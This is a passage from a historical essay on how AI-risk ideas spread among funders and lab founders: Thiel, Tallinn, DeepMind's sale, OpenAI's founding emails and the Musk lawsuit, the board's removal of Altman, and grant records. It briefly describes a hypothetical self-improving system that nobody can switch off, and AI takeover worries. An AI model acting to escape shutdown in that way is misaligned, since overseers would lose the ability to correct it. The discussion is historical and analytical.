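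Yudkowsky therefore seems to have introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and perhaps gave Legg some of his worry about AI. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, so that ambition did not come from Yudkowsky. Hassabis and Legg were speakers at the Summit, which Thiel had helped to found, so they might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help. It is harder to imagine them reaching him in 2010 without the Summit. Concern about AI did not deter the founders, and it gave them a reason to try to build it first.

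### Lunch at SpaceX

About two years later, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's firm, which had invested in both SpaceX and DeepMind. Nosek probably introduced them, since he had championed DeepMind and was a friend of Musk's, but Metz and colleagues mention only the conference.

Hassabis arranged a tour of Musk's rocket factory, then had lunch with him in the cafeteria. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them. In the New York Times version, Musk had not thought of that danger, was lost for words, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. In Mallaby's version, Hassabis said his AI could build its own rocket, and after a long silence Musk said he wanted to do AI too.

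In one version, Musk is frightened and wants to keep watch. In the other, he has found a project more important than his own and wants to own it. Either motive would explain the investment, and he may well have had both. The anecdote also suits both men, since it shows Hassabis winning an argument with Musk and dates Musk's worry to before his falling-out with Google.

If the lunch went roughly as they describe it, the person who alarmed Musk was the head of an AI company who was looking for investors. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was there. The network still played a part, because Thiel's firm had funded the company and arranged the conference, but the rationalists' writing reached Musk second-hand, if at all. Hassabis made his point by noticing a gap in Musk's plan, and he didn't need the full argument about orthogonality and instrumental goals to do it.

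### Tallinn looks for a bug

Fortune (2020) tells the same story about Tallinn, claiming that investing in DeepMind first made him worry that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. Tallinn remembers the worry coming before the investment. He told a conference in 2018 that he had picked up the main idea on Overcoming Bias when Yudkowsky was writing there. Yudkowsky had moved to LessWrong by 2009, and DeepMind was founded in 2010. Tallinn has also said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The dates support Tallinn's account, and Fortune may have wrongly applied a story about Musk to him as well.

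Tallinn found the idea of recursive self-improvement, the modern name for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, persuasive. He imagined an accident in a laboratory where researchers are training a system to get better at learning. The system starts to improve the way it improves, and soon nobody can switch it off. He looked for a flaw in this argument as he would look for a bug in a program. When he couldn't find one, he gave the argument some probability of being right.

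He thought programming had prepared him for this by teaching him to notice when a claim rests on a metaphor that no machine could carry out, and by teaching him humility, because programmers run code they are certain will work and find that it doesn't. The second lesson is a problem for his method, because nobody can run an argument about superintelligence to see whether it fails. Robin Hanson objected that getting smarter may become harder faster than the machine gets smarter. His objection is to a factual assumption behind the argument, so a search for bugs in the reasoning could easily miss it.

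By 2018 Tallinn was less sure about how AI would go wrong. He thought deep learning might produce systems about as capable as people that still did not understand their own workings. In that case there would be no sudden intelligence explosion, but humans would no longer be the best planners on Earth, a situation he expected to be unstable. He said he missed the days when there was "one fairly crisp idea" to worry about.

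Over about ten years, Tallinn backed between 10 and 20 organisations and projects, giving each a small amount at first and more to those that lasted. Helping to build Skype had earned him a reputation for practical work, and he also deliberately used it to lend credibility to arguments that he believed but that sounded odd coming from the people who made them.

Tallinn persuaded at least one person, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. They shared a taxi in Copenhagen at a time when Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price told the story in a New York Times essay. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge institute that grew out of the conversation, keeps a copy on its website. According to Tallinn, Price had heard the arguments many times before, and wrote that he began to take them seriously because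 a man with a practical reputation in software did. Price's account is some of the best evidence in this history that personal contact changed a mind, because he wrote it within about two years of the taxi ride and people rarely admit that they were persuaded by who made an argument rather than by the argument itself.

Price and Tallinn founded the centre with Martin Rees about a decade after Rees's remark about the visionary fringe. The centre would study some of the same possibilities, and being based at Cambridge made them easier for other academics to discuss.

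In 2018 Tallinn still thought that unemployment was the most alarming effect of AI that people could mention in respectable settings, so he tried calling AI an environmental risk. He argued that people would die within minutes if the temperature changed by a hundred degrees, and that a machine has no need to keep the planet comfortable for them. He also thought governments could agree on this wording, whereas a statement of principles that mentioned human rights might keep China out. Tallinn was looking for a more acceptable way to describe the danger, much as Yudkowsky had looked for a "smaller, slimmer" version of the Singularity in 1996.

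### Google buys DeepMind

Larry Page wanted to buy DeepMind after he saw its program play Atari games. Mallaby adds that Page's father had been an academic who worked on early AI. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Musk bragged to Page about his stake in DeepMind, which possibly prompted Google to buy the company. Musk later tried to keep it from Page.

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed this was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. Then researchers became more expensive to hire. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy, and they put themselves up for auction. DeepMind dropped out early. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million so that the three could go to Google. Metz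 and colleagues had documents for these figures, so this part of the story is better supported than the scenes in living rooms and cafeterias. With salaries rising and Thiel's firm no longer investing, Hassabis decided he had to sell DeepMind.

The founders required that the buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg offered them more money on behalf of Facebook but would not accept these conditions. Mallaby gives a different reason for turning Facebook down. At dinner at Zuckerberg's house, Hassabis heard Zuckerberg enthuse about AI, so he brought up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't mean any of it.

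Hassabis comes across as principled in one version and shrewd in the other, and he may have been both. The difference matters for the claim that AI companies talk about catastrophe for commercial reasons. If the founders gave up a larger payout to get an ethics board, that is better evidence of their concern than anything they said about it. If Hassabis chose as he did because he thought Zuckerberg was a poor judge of technology, the choice is much weaker evidence.

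Musk heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013. In the extract from Isaacson's biography that Time published, he and Nosek tried to raise the money to stop it. At a party in Los Angeles, they went into a closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. Isaacson writes that Musk had already argued with Page about whether it would be a loss if machines replaced humans. Mallaby doubts that protecting humanity was Musk's whole motive, and attributes the attempt to his wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Mallaby says that Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk did not have enough computers.

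Each biographer is kinder to his own subject. They agree that Musk tried and failed, and that Google's purchase became public in January 2014. Metz and colleagues give the price as $650 million, and Mallaby gives it as £400 million. Page's reasons are known from other people's accounts, and nothing in those accounts suggests that he bought DeepMind to help machines replace humanity. A good demonstration and a family interest in AI are enough to explain the purchase.

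The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, nineteen months after the announcement, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk attended, as did Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Before the end of the year Musk had co-founded OpenAI, and Hoffman later sat on its board. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was furious, because he thought the two had listened to DeepMind's plans in a meeting held in good faith and then used what they heard against him. That is Hassabis's side, but even on a kinder view of Musk, people who were about to help a rival could hardly act as DeepMind's neutral overseers. Google had kept its promise to hold a meeting, but it's much less clear that DeepMind ever got the independent control its founders had asked for.

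### Thiel turns against the people he funded

Thiel has since come to see the people he funded as an obstacle to progress. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Hagey's book, quotes him calling them "black-pilled and Luddite" ("black-pilled" is internet slang for having given up hope). In a talk that was online by January 2023, he dated a change in attitude to around 2010. By this account, the people he backed had meant to build the future but lost their nerve.

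His giving at the time fits the first half of that story. In February 2006 he put up $100,000 to match donations to the Singularity Institute, and in September he announced $3.5 million for anti-ageing research. Two years later he pledged $500,000 to an institute that wanted to build settlements at sea. His foundation describes its support for AI research, life extension and sea settlements as a way to advance technology. The Singularity Institute would have looked like another project of this kind.

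The second half is less convincing. By 2005 the institute had been publishing on how to make AI benevolent for four years, and Yudkowsky dates his own full change of mind to 2002. Thiel could have read all this before he donated. The remedy did change later. In the 2000s Yudkowsky still hoped that a careful group would build a safe superintelligence, but by 2025 he wanted an international treaty to stop everyone from building one. A donor who liked the first plan could reasonably feel that he had paid for something else.

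Keach Hagey's book opens with a dinner in Los Angeles in November 2023 at which Thiel warned Altman about an apocalyptic strain of thinking around AI, according to a reader's summary, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey — Summary*. That same month, members of OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. The warning looks prophetic, which is a reason to treat the account with caution, because people forget warnings that came to nothing, and a witness who recalls this one afterwards knows which words turned out to matter.

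Recordings obtained by the Washington Post confirm what Thiel said in San Francisco in September 2025. In the first of a series of lectures on the Antichrist, he argued that people in the 17th or 18th century would have expected the Antichrist to be a mad scientist. The modern Antichrist, he said, would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate campaigner] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]". Thiel was naming Yudkowsky as an example of the type, not claiming that he was the Antichrist.

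The remark follows from Thiel's other views. He expects the Antichrist to promise peace and safety and to deliver a world government under which nothing new happens. He also regards AI as the only technology likely to prevent stagnation. Anyone who calls for a treaty to stop AI in the name of safety therefore closely fits his description of the Antichrist. An opponent can accept every step of this argument except the assumption that stagnation is a worse danger than AI, which is where Thiel and Yudkowsky disagree.

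Gizmodo pointed out the irony that Thiel had helped to start Yudkowsky's career. Since the quarrel, Thiel has had no reason to exaggerate what he did for the institute, so his early support is one of the most reliable facts in the story. The quarrel also counts against the idea that the funders dictated the message, because Thiel paid for a large part of the institute's budget for years and it ended up arguing for the opposite of what he wanted.

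## Court records: Musk, Page and the founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders left better public records than Thiel or Tallinn because they ended up in court. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, accusing them of turning a charity he had paid for into a business. The court filings made dozens of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published more in March and December 2024 to defend itself. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts both sets in order.

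The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another years before the lawsuit, but weaker evidence of what they thought. Each side released what helped its case, and the emails have whole paragraphs blacked out. One reader of the collection added that people discuss power by phone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

### A verdict about dates

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo the company's for-profit structure. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and took two hours to find unanimously that he had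 sued too late.

The two sides disagreed about when the time limit for suing began to run. According to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. One email exchange supports OpenAI's position. On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the company, explaining that the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Five days later Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. The archive contains no objection from Musk to the plan itself until October 2022, when he called it a "bait and switch".

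The jurors decided that Musk's claims were late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, has answers only to the questions about timing. Musk wrote afterwards that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The jurors had just decided a similar question against him.

Musk promised to appeal, but the appeal does not seem to have progressed. A losing party normally has to wait until the whole case ends before appealing, and other claims in the lawsuit, mainly about competition, are still before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. On 19 May Musk asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the part he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August, found no such judgment and no notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para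 marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. MLex (2026) reports that the judge has appointed a mediator for the remaining claims.

If the appeal goes ahead, the jury's verdict may matter little because the jury was only advisory. *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes a law professor as saying that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Musk would have to overturn the judge's own decision, and she has said that a substantial amount of evidence supports it.

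### The quarrel with Page

On the first day of testimony, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and that OpenAI, which he helped to found, exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, explains the word as someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. By Musk's account, the two men met in 2015, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously.

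The word, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from animal ethics, where it describes people who care less about a creature because of its species. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark also reports that Page used it against Musk, and he explains Page's view, which he calls "digital utopianism", more fully. On this view, digital life is a natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Page thought that life would need to be digital to spread through the galaxy, and he worried that fear of AI would delay this. Musk kept asking Page why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about.

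Part of Page's view is reasonable. If a machine can suffer or enjoy itself, the fact that it is made of silicon is a poor reason to ignore that. But a person can accept this and still object to being replaced, just as she can respect her neighbours and still object if they take her house. Page's view also depends on the successors having lives worth living. Bostrom's sand-counting machine might have no experiences, and a galaxy of such machines would be a loss by Page's standard. Musk's question was therefore a good one even for someone who shared Page's values.

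Page did not deny that machines would surpass people. He seems to have expected much the same future as Musk and to have welcomed it. Musk's other well-known critic, Mark Zuckerberg, thought the danger far-fetched. He called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient unless people really messed something up, and in April 2016 the New York Times asked Musk to respond.

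Accounts differ on when the quarrel happened. Isaacson's biography puts it before Musk's attempt to block the DeepMind sale at the end of 2013. A New York Times article by Metz and colleagues places the insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Musk told the court it happened in 2015. Musk and Page were old friends and may well have had the same argument more than once.

If the New York Times is right that the quarrel took place in July 2015, Musk's story about OpenAI cannot be literally true. Altman proposed the lab to him on 25 May 2015, and Musk agreed to a detailed outline on 24 June. An insult in July could have made him more determined, but the project was already planned. If the quarrel took place in 2013, it came early enough for his story to be true, but Google bought DeepMind soon afterwards, which gave Musk a more practical reason to want a rival. No legible email in the archive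 mentions Page or the insult.

Page appears never to have given his own account in public, and Roytburg quotes no reply from him. Accounts of his views come from Musk, from Tegmark, whose institute Musk helped to fund, and from journalists who spoke to other people. Of the two men, only Musk has given his side in court under oath, and he was seeking $150 billion and had a strong interest in showing that he founded OpenAI for humanity's sake.

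### Someone other than Google

In the earliest email in *OpenAI Email Archives*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get the kind of pay a successful startup offers. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

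Altman moved very quickly from "nobody can stop this" to "we should do it first". People who cannot stop a technology can still try to slow it down, regulate it or do safety research that any builder could use. Altman did promise to support all regulation, but on 24 June he advised holding back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, so that he could present it as the thoughts of someone already building AI.

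In the same June email, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He thought the safest future was one in which many people held the power of AI, and he wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He proposed five people to decide what counted as the good of the world when this was unclear: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

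A commenter on the archive writes that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. If so, the network's ideas reached OpenAI's founders directly. Altman's November plan for the bylaws fits this. He wanted the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", which suggests he expected the lab to make more than ordinary software.

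Most of the correspondence that autumn concerned hiring and money. Brockman planned to announce $100 million in funding, but Musk raised the figure to $1 billion because the smaller one would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever nobody else provided, and eventually gave $38 million, less than 4% of the total. When he and Altman polished the opening of the announcement in December, both drafts mentioned benefiting humanity and keeping power out of a few hands, but not extinction. This is only weak evidence that they weren't worried about extinction, since Musk said the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented staff.

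Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted wrote to warn Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe, and recommended a blog post by the rationalist Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarised the post for the others. It argued that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this, but answered that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, that "open" meant sharing the benefits and not necessarily the science, and that publishing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

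At least one rationalist publicly questioned OpenAI's plan within days of its launch, and its founders privately accepted part of his argument. The network helped inspire the company and also supplied some of its first critics.

By February 2016 Musk was writing mainly about DeepMind. He thought its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He also told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

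### Who would be in charge

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that progress now depended on much bigger computers. He guessed that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, but OpenAI had nowhere near that much. Musk and the other founders began to discuss a for-profit company that could raise the money. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

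OpenAI wrote this as a defendant, but the messages support most of it. On 4 September Brockman reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members, and that he would be comfortable with about a quarter of the influence. Two days later he registered a company for the purpose.

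Sutskever and Brockman doubted that Musk would give up control. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the negotiation had shown how important absolute control was to Musk, whatever he said about the future. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Like Musk, they feared that Demis Hassabis might create one, so they argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would give no more money until they committed to staying with the nonprofit.

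They did commit, but OpenAI still needed money. One idea was to sell a digital currency to the public, but this worried OpenAI's safety staff, and Musk rejected it as a threat to OpenAI's credibility. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of submissions to a leading AI conference, which showed Google far ahead with 83. Musk told the founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy thought the best hope was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for the research by selling self-driving cars. Musk agreed and forwarded the proposal, adding that even then OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

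Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he told the founders that without dramatic change their chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google was zero, "Not 1%", and that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI did need that much money, but his estimate of its chances proved wrong because it managed to raise it.

### Fear, rivalry or control

The founders feared both an AGI dictatorship, in which one person or company controls the machine, and the disaster that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, in which nobody does. Their emails often conflate the two. Spreading AI widely might prevent the dictatorship, but it could make the other disaster more likely, which was roughly Alexander's complaint.

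Musk's emails are mostly about dictatorship. Answering Zuckerberg's criticism in April 2016, he said that he and the others had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person. Michigan Public (2026) describes the founders' shared concern in the same way. Musk wrote a great deal about recruiting and budgets, and almost nothing about how to make AI safe. Brockman came closest to the argument about extinction. In January 2018 he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and urged more work on controlling AI instead of what he called the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed elsewhere.

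Both fear and ambition would lead Musk to demand control, so the demand doesn't show that his fear was only a cover for ambition. Someone who believes that AGI will give its owner enormous power, and who trusts himself more than Hassabis or Page, will naturally want to control it. By 2015 Musk had also already tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind, and he had no AI company of his own to promote.

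His departure is better evidence of his motives. If preventing a disaster had been his only aim, he could have stayed on the board as a check on the others, even without owning the company. Instead he told them in January 2018 that he would cut his involvement to almost nothing unless they fixed things. His pessimism partly explains this, since he had little reason to supervise a lab he expected to fail. But he also minded that people might credit or blame him for work he didn't direct. In court, OpenAI's lawyer put it down to "sour grapes". Fear seems to have brought Musk into the project, with fear of Google in particular setting its pace, while the fight over control explains why he left.

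### The board removes Altman

In their September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman also addressed a section to Altman. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Altman told an intermediary that he had lost a lot of trust in them too.

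In November 2023 Sutskever and three outside directors dismissed Altman, who returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many people blamed effective altruism, because two of the outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. One would expect them to object to a particular system or to the pace of the work if they had acted because they thought OpenAI was about to build something dangerous.

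Sutskever gave a similar reason under oath in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, and he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. His testimony is good evidence that he distrusted Altman, but weaker evidence that the distrust was deserved. The 2017 email makes the distrust easier to believe because Sutskever raised some of the same doubts in it, six years before he had a dismissal to justify.

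Other parts of the deposition better fit the effective altruism explanation. Sutskever recalled executives warning that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner answering that this would be consistent with its mission. He also described merger discussions with Anthropic. These are startling ideas for the directors of a very valuable company, but OpenAI had promised in its charter, which Altman showed to Musk in April 2018, that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A director could therefore think that the mission might matter more than the company without being an effective altruist.

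The directors' concern about AI is also hard to separate from their distrust of the chief executive. A director who thinks AGI could end in catastrophe has more need to trust the chief executive than a director of an ordinary software company does. The testimony suggests that distrust was the immediate cause, and that concern about AI made the directors less willing to tolerate a chief executive they didn't trust.

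### Did the warning speed up the race?

Critics of the network, including some of its own members, argue that the concern helped to cause the danger it was about. The argument goes like this:

1. Fear of dangerous AI led people to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. These companies made powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.
3. Faster progress and fiercer competition left less time to make AI safe.
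4. Therefore the concern made a catastrophe more likely.

The claim about motives is strongest for OpenAI, because Altman proposed the lab in the email where he asked whether anyone could stop AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a company that they said would put safety first. DeepMind is a weaker case, because without the network Hassabis might have raised the money later, or pursued his ambition at a university or at Google.

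The emails also give some support to the claim about speed. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his staff and proposed paying each of them another $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016 Brockman was comparing offers from Google, Facebook and Apple, and Musk told him to offer more. Such competition draws people into a field, but much of it only moves them between employers. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, where he would presumably have gone on doing AI research, so not all of his work at OpenAI was extra progress.

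The founders knew that a race could be dangerous. The charter warns of a competition "without time for adequate safety precautions" and offers to drop out of one. It also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That argument is the best answer to the third step. A careful company at the front can study the most capable systems, and governments may listen to it. Without it, a careless company might have led instead. Whether these benefits outweigh the added pressure depends on how careful the company remains when it is behind. The charter leaves the details of the promise to stop competing to "case by case agreements".

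The usual reply to this argument is that somebody else would have built the technology anyway, and Karpathy's email of January 2018 supports it. He thought that progress came mainly from computing power and data, that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that Google could easily copy whatever OpenAI published. He put DeepMind's 2016 running costs at around $250 million, not counting computers, when Google's parent company was making about $20 billion in profit. Google had the money, researchers and chips, and even without Yudkowsky's influence it could see that AI might be useful.

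This makes it likely that powerful AI would have arrived without the network, but it doesn't show when, or how many companies would have been racing to build it. By 2015 Google had bought DeepMind, and Altman and Musk could see no serious rival to it. With nobody forcing it to hurry, one dominant company might have moved slowly, or it might have become the dictatorship they feared. They founded OpenAI to compete with it. A few years later some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, and they could say, with more justification than Altman had in 2015, that AGI was coming whether they built it or not.

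## Grant records and tax filings: who paid for what

Thirteen years before OpenAI opened with a promise of $1 billion, Brian and Sabine Atkins were supporting Yudkowsky's full-time work on superintelligence with $24,000 a year and the use of a house. Money troubles forced them to stop in November 2002. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that he had some savings and four months' money from an earlier donor. After that he would have to take a job and work on the Singularity in his spare time, which he said he would count as a failure.

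He also thought most big foundations would be no use, partly because they were run by "committees whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He hoped instead for a small foundation whose one or two founders could decide quickly, or more probably a rich individual. That fairly describes Peter Thiel and most of the people who paid for this work over the next twenty years. Private wealth mattered more to this cause than it would have to a respectable one, because people spending their own money don't have to defend a strange idea to colleagues.

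### One donor's share

Thiel began donating within a few years. *SIAI* (2011), written by an outsider who was deciding whether to donate, examined the institute's tax filings and found that donations had risen sharply from 2006, when the big donors appeared. In 2007 three of them gave a total of $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The outsider had expected a broad base of small donors and admitted being badly wrong. The filings also record a theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's income.

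How much did the institute depend on Thiel? The rough figures its staff gave GiveWell in February 2011 made his $250,000 between 36% and 50% of a year's income. The tax data for 2010, in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, allow a better estimate, if we assume that the whole gift fell in that year:

- Share of donations: $250,000 ÷ $756,002 = 33%
- Share of all revenue, including Singularity Summit income: $250,000 ÷ $914,898 = 27%

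Thiel supplied about a third of the institute's donations and a little over a quarter of its income. The institute ended 2010 with a surplus of $270,229, slightly more than he gave, so it could have paid that year's bills without him but would have had almost nothing left over. He had also helped to start the conference that brought in most of its non-donation revenue.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which runs to April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation's lifetime giving as $1,627,000. MIRI took in about $61.6 million in donations from 2010 to 2024, 42% of it in 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were high. Thiel's giving is minor next to that total, but a ranking by size doesn't show that he gave most of it when the institute was small and few others would fund it.

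According to the filings, Yudkowsky earned $103,120 in 2014, $188,233 in 2022 and $599,970 in 2024. His 2024 salary cannot explain why he adopted the view that AI is dangerous more than twenty years earlier, though one could reasonably ask whether it makes it harder for him to change his mind.

### Oxford

James Martin's gift to Oxford came before either the rationalist movement or effective altruism had taken shape. Martin had made his fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books, many of them about the future. In 2005 he gave the university more than £70 million, at the time the largest donation in its history. Ough (2025) explains in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, enough to employ a few people for three years. Martin had already produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. According to institute legend,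 the university sat the two men together at dinner and Bostrom talked Martin into donating. Bostrom says there was no single turning point, and Martin is no longer alive to give his account.

Martin's money left Bostrom free to choose his subject and was not specifically for warnings about superintelligence. In its early years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, with some work on global catastrophes. Its staff turned towards AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning improved, and this progress seems to have influenced Bostrom's choice of subject. A chapter on AI in the book he was writing grew into *Superintelligence*.

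### The 2015 grant round

Until 2015 most of the money went to people who were already worried about superintelligence. Elon Musk changed that in January 2015, shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, by giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI used much of it to run an open competition for researchers.

FLI asked for proposals on keeping AI safe and beneficial as it became more capable, and ruled out projects that would only make AI more capable. Lawyers, economists and philosophers could apply as well as computer scientists. Nearly 300 teams sent in short proposals by the beginning of March. FLI invited the more promising ones to write full proposals, which outside experts reviewed. On 1 July it announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. They shared roughly $7 million, which was more than four times MIRI's income for the year, and the average grant was about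 $189,000. Open Philanthropy had added about $1.2 million to Musk's money so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals.

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy, and MIRI won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Most winners had more modest aims. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford wanted machines to learn people's preferences by watching their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Heather Roff wanted to keep weapons under meaningful human control.

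A researcher could want all of these things without expecting AI to kill anyone, so we can infer little from the round about how many academics shared the concern. But it did get nearly 300 teams to explain in writing how their work would make AI safer or more beneficial, and it gave 37 of them a reason to keep working on the question for two or three years. It also let computer scientists study AI safety without first joining Yudkowsky's movement.

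### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky left a better record of how he was persuaded than any other funder. It begins in June 2010 with GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post he wrote because readers kept asking whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. He knew the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a talk with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. The community interested him before he had any settled view about AI, partly because so many of its members thought hard about how to do as much good as possible.

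By February 2011 he accepted more of the argument than his later reputation as a critic suggests. According to notes that GiveWell published, he told the institute's staff that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk, and that a friendly one would be "astronomically beneficial" if somebody built it first. He doubted that this team could help, because he found few of its achievements impressive and the well-known people who ought to understand the subject mostly ignored the team.

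Patents or successful products would have impressed Karnofsky, but the institute's staff were wary of both because spreading knowledge of how to build general AI might be dangerous. They may have been sincere, but an institute with no special knowledge could have given the same reason. Karnofsky replied that anyone with rare insight into AI should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed, though they said they were still discussing the question. They agreed with him that a tiny chance of saving the world was not enough to justify a donation.

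Karnofsky had not known that Jaan Tallinn was a donor. The staff told him that Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal and had found nobody. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind, but their conversation that year did not. In May 2012 he published the critique that proposed building AI as a tool. He also argued that a machine maximising a goal its designers believed to be friendly would be extremely dangerous, because they might have made a mistake. He thought the institute's scenario needed too many specific things to happen together, and he advised people not to donate to the institute.

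Four years later he made AI risk one of Open Philanthropy's main priorities. He published his case in May 2016, judging the problem by its importance, how few others were working on it and how much a funder could do. He defined "transformative" AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. That September he wrote an essay about issues on which he had changed his mind, including AI. He had expected AI experts to have good answers to the argument, but after years of conversations and the public debate over *Superintelligence*, he had not found them. He had also come to think better of effective altruists.

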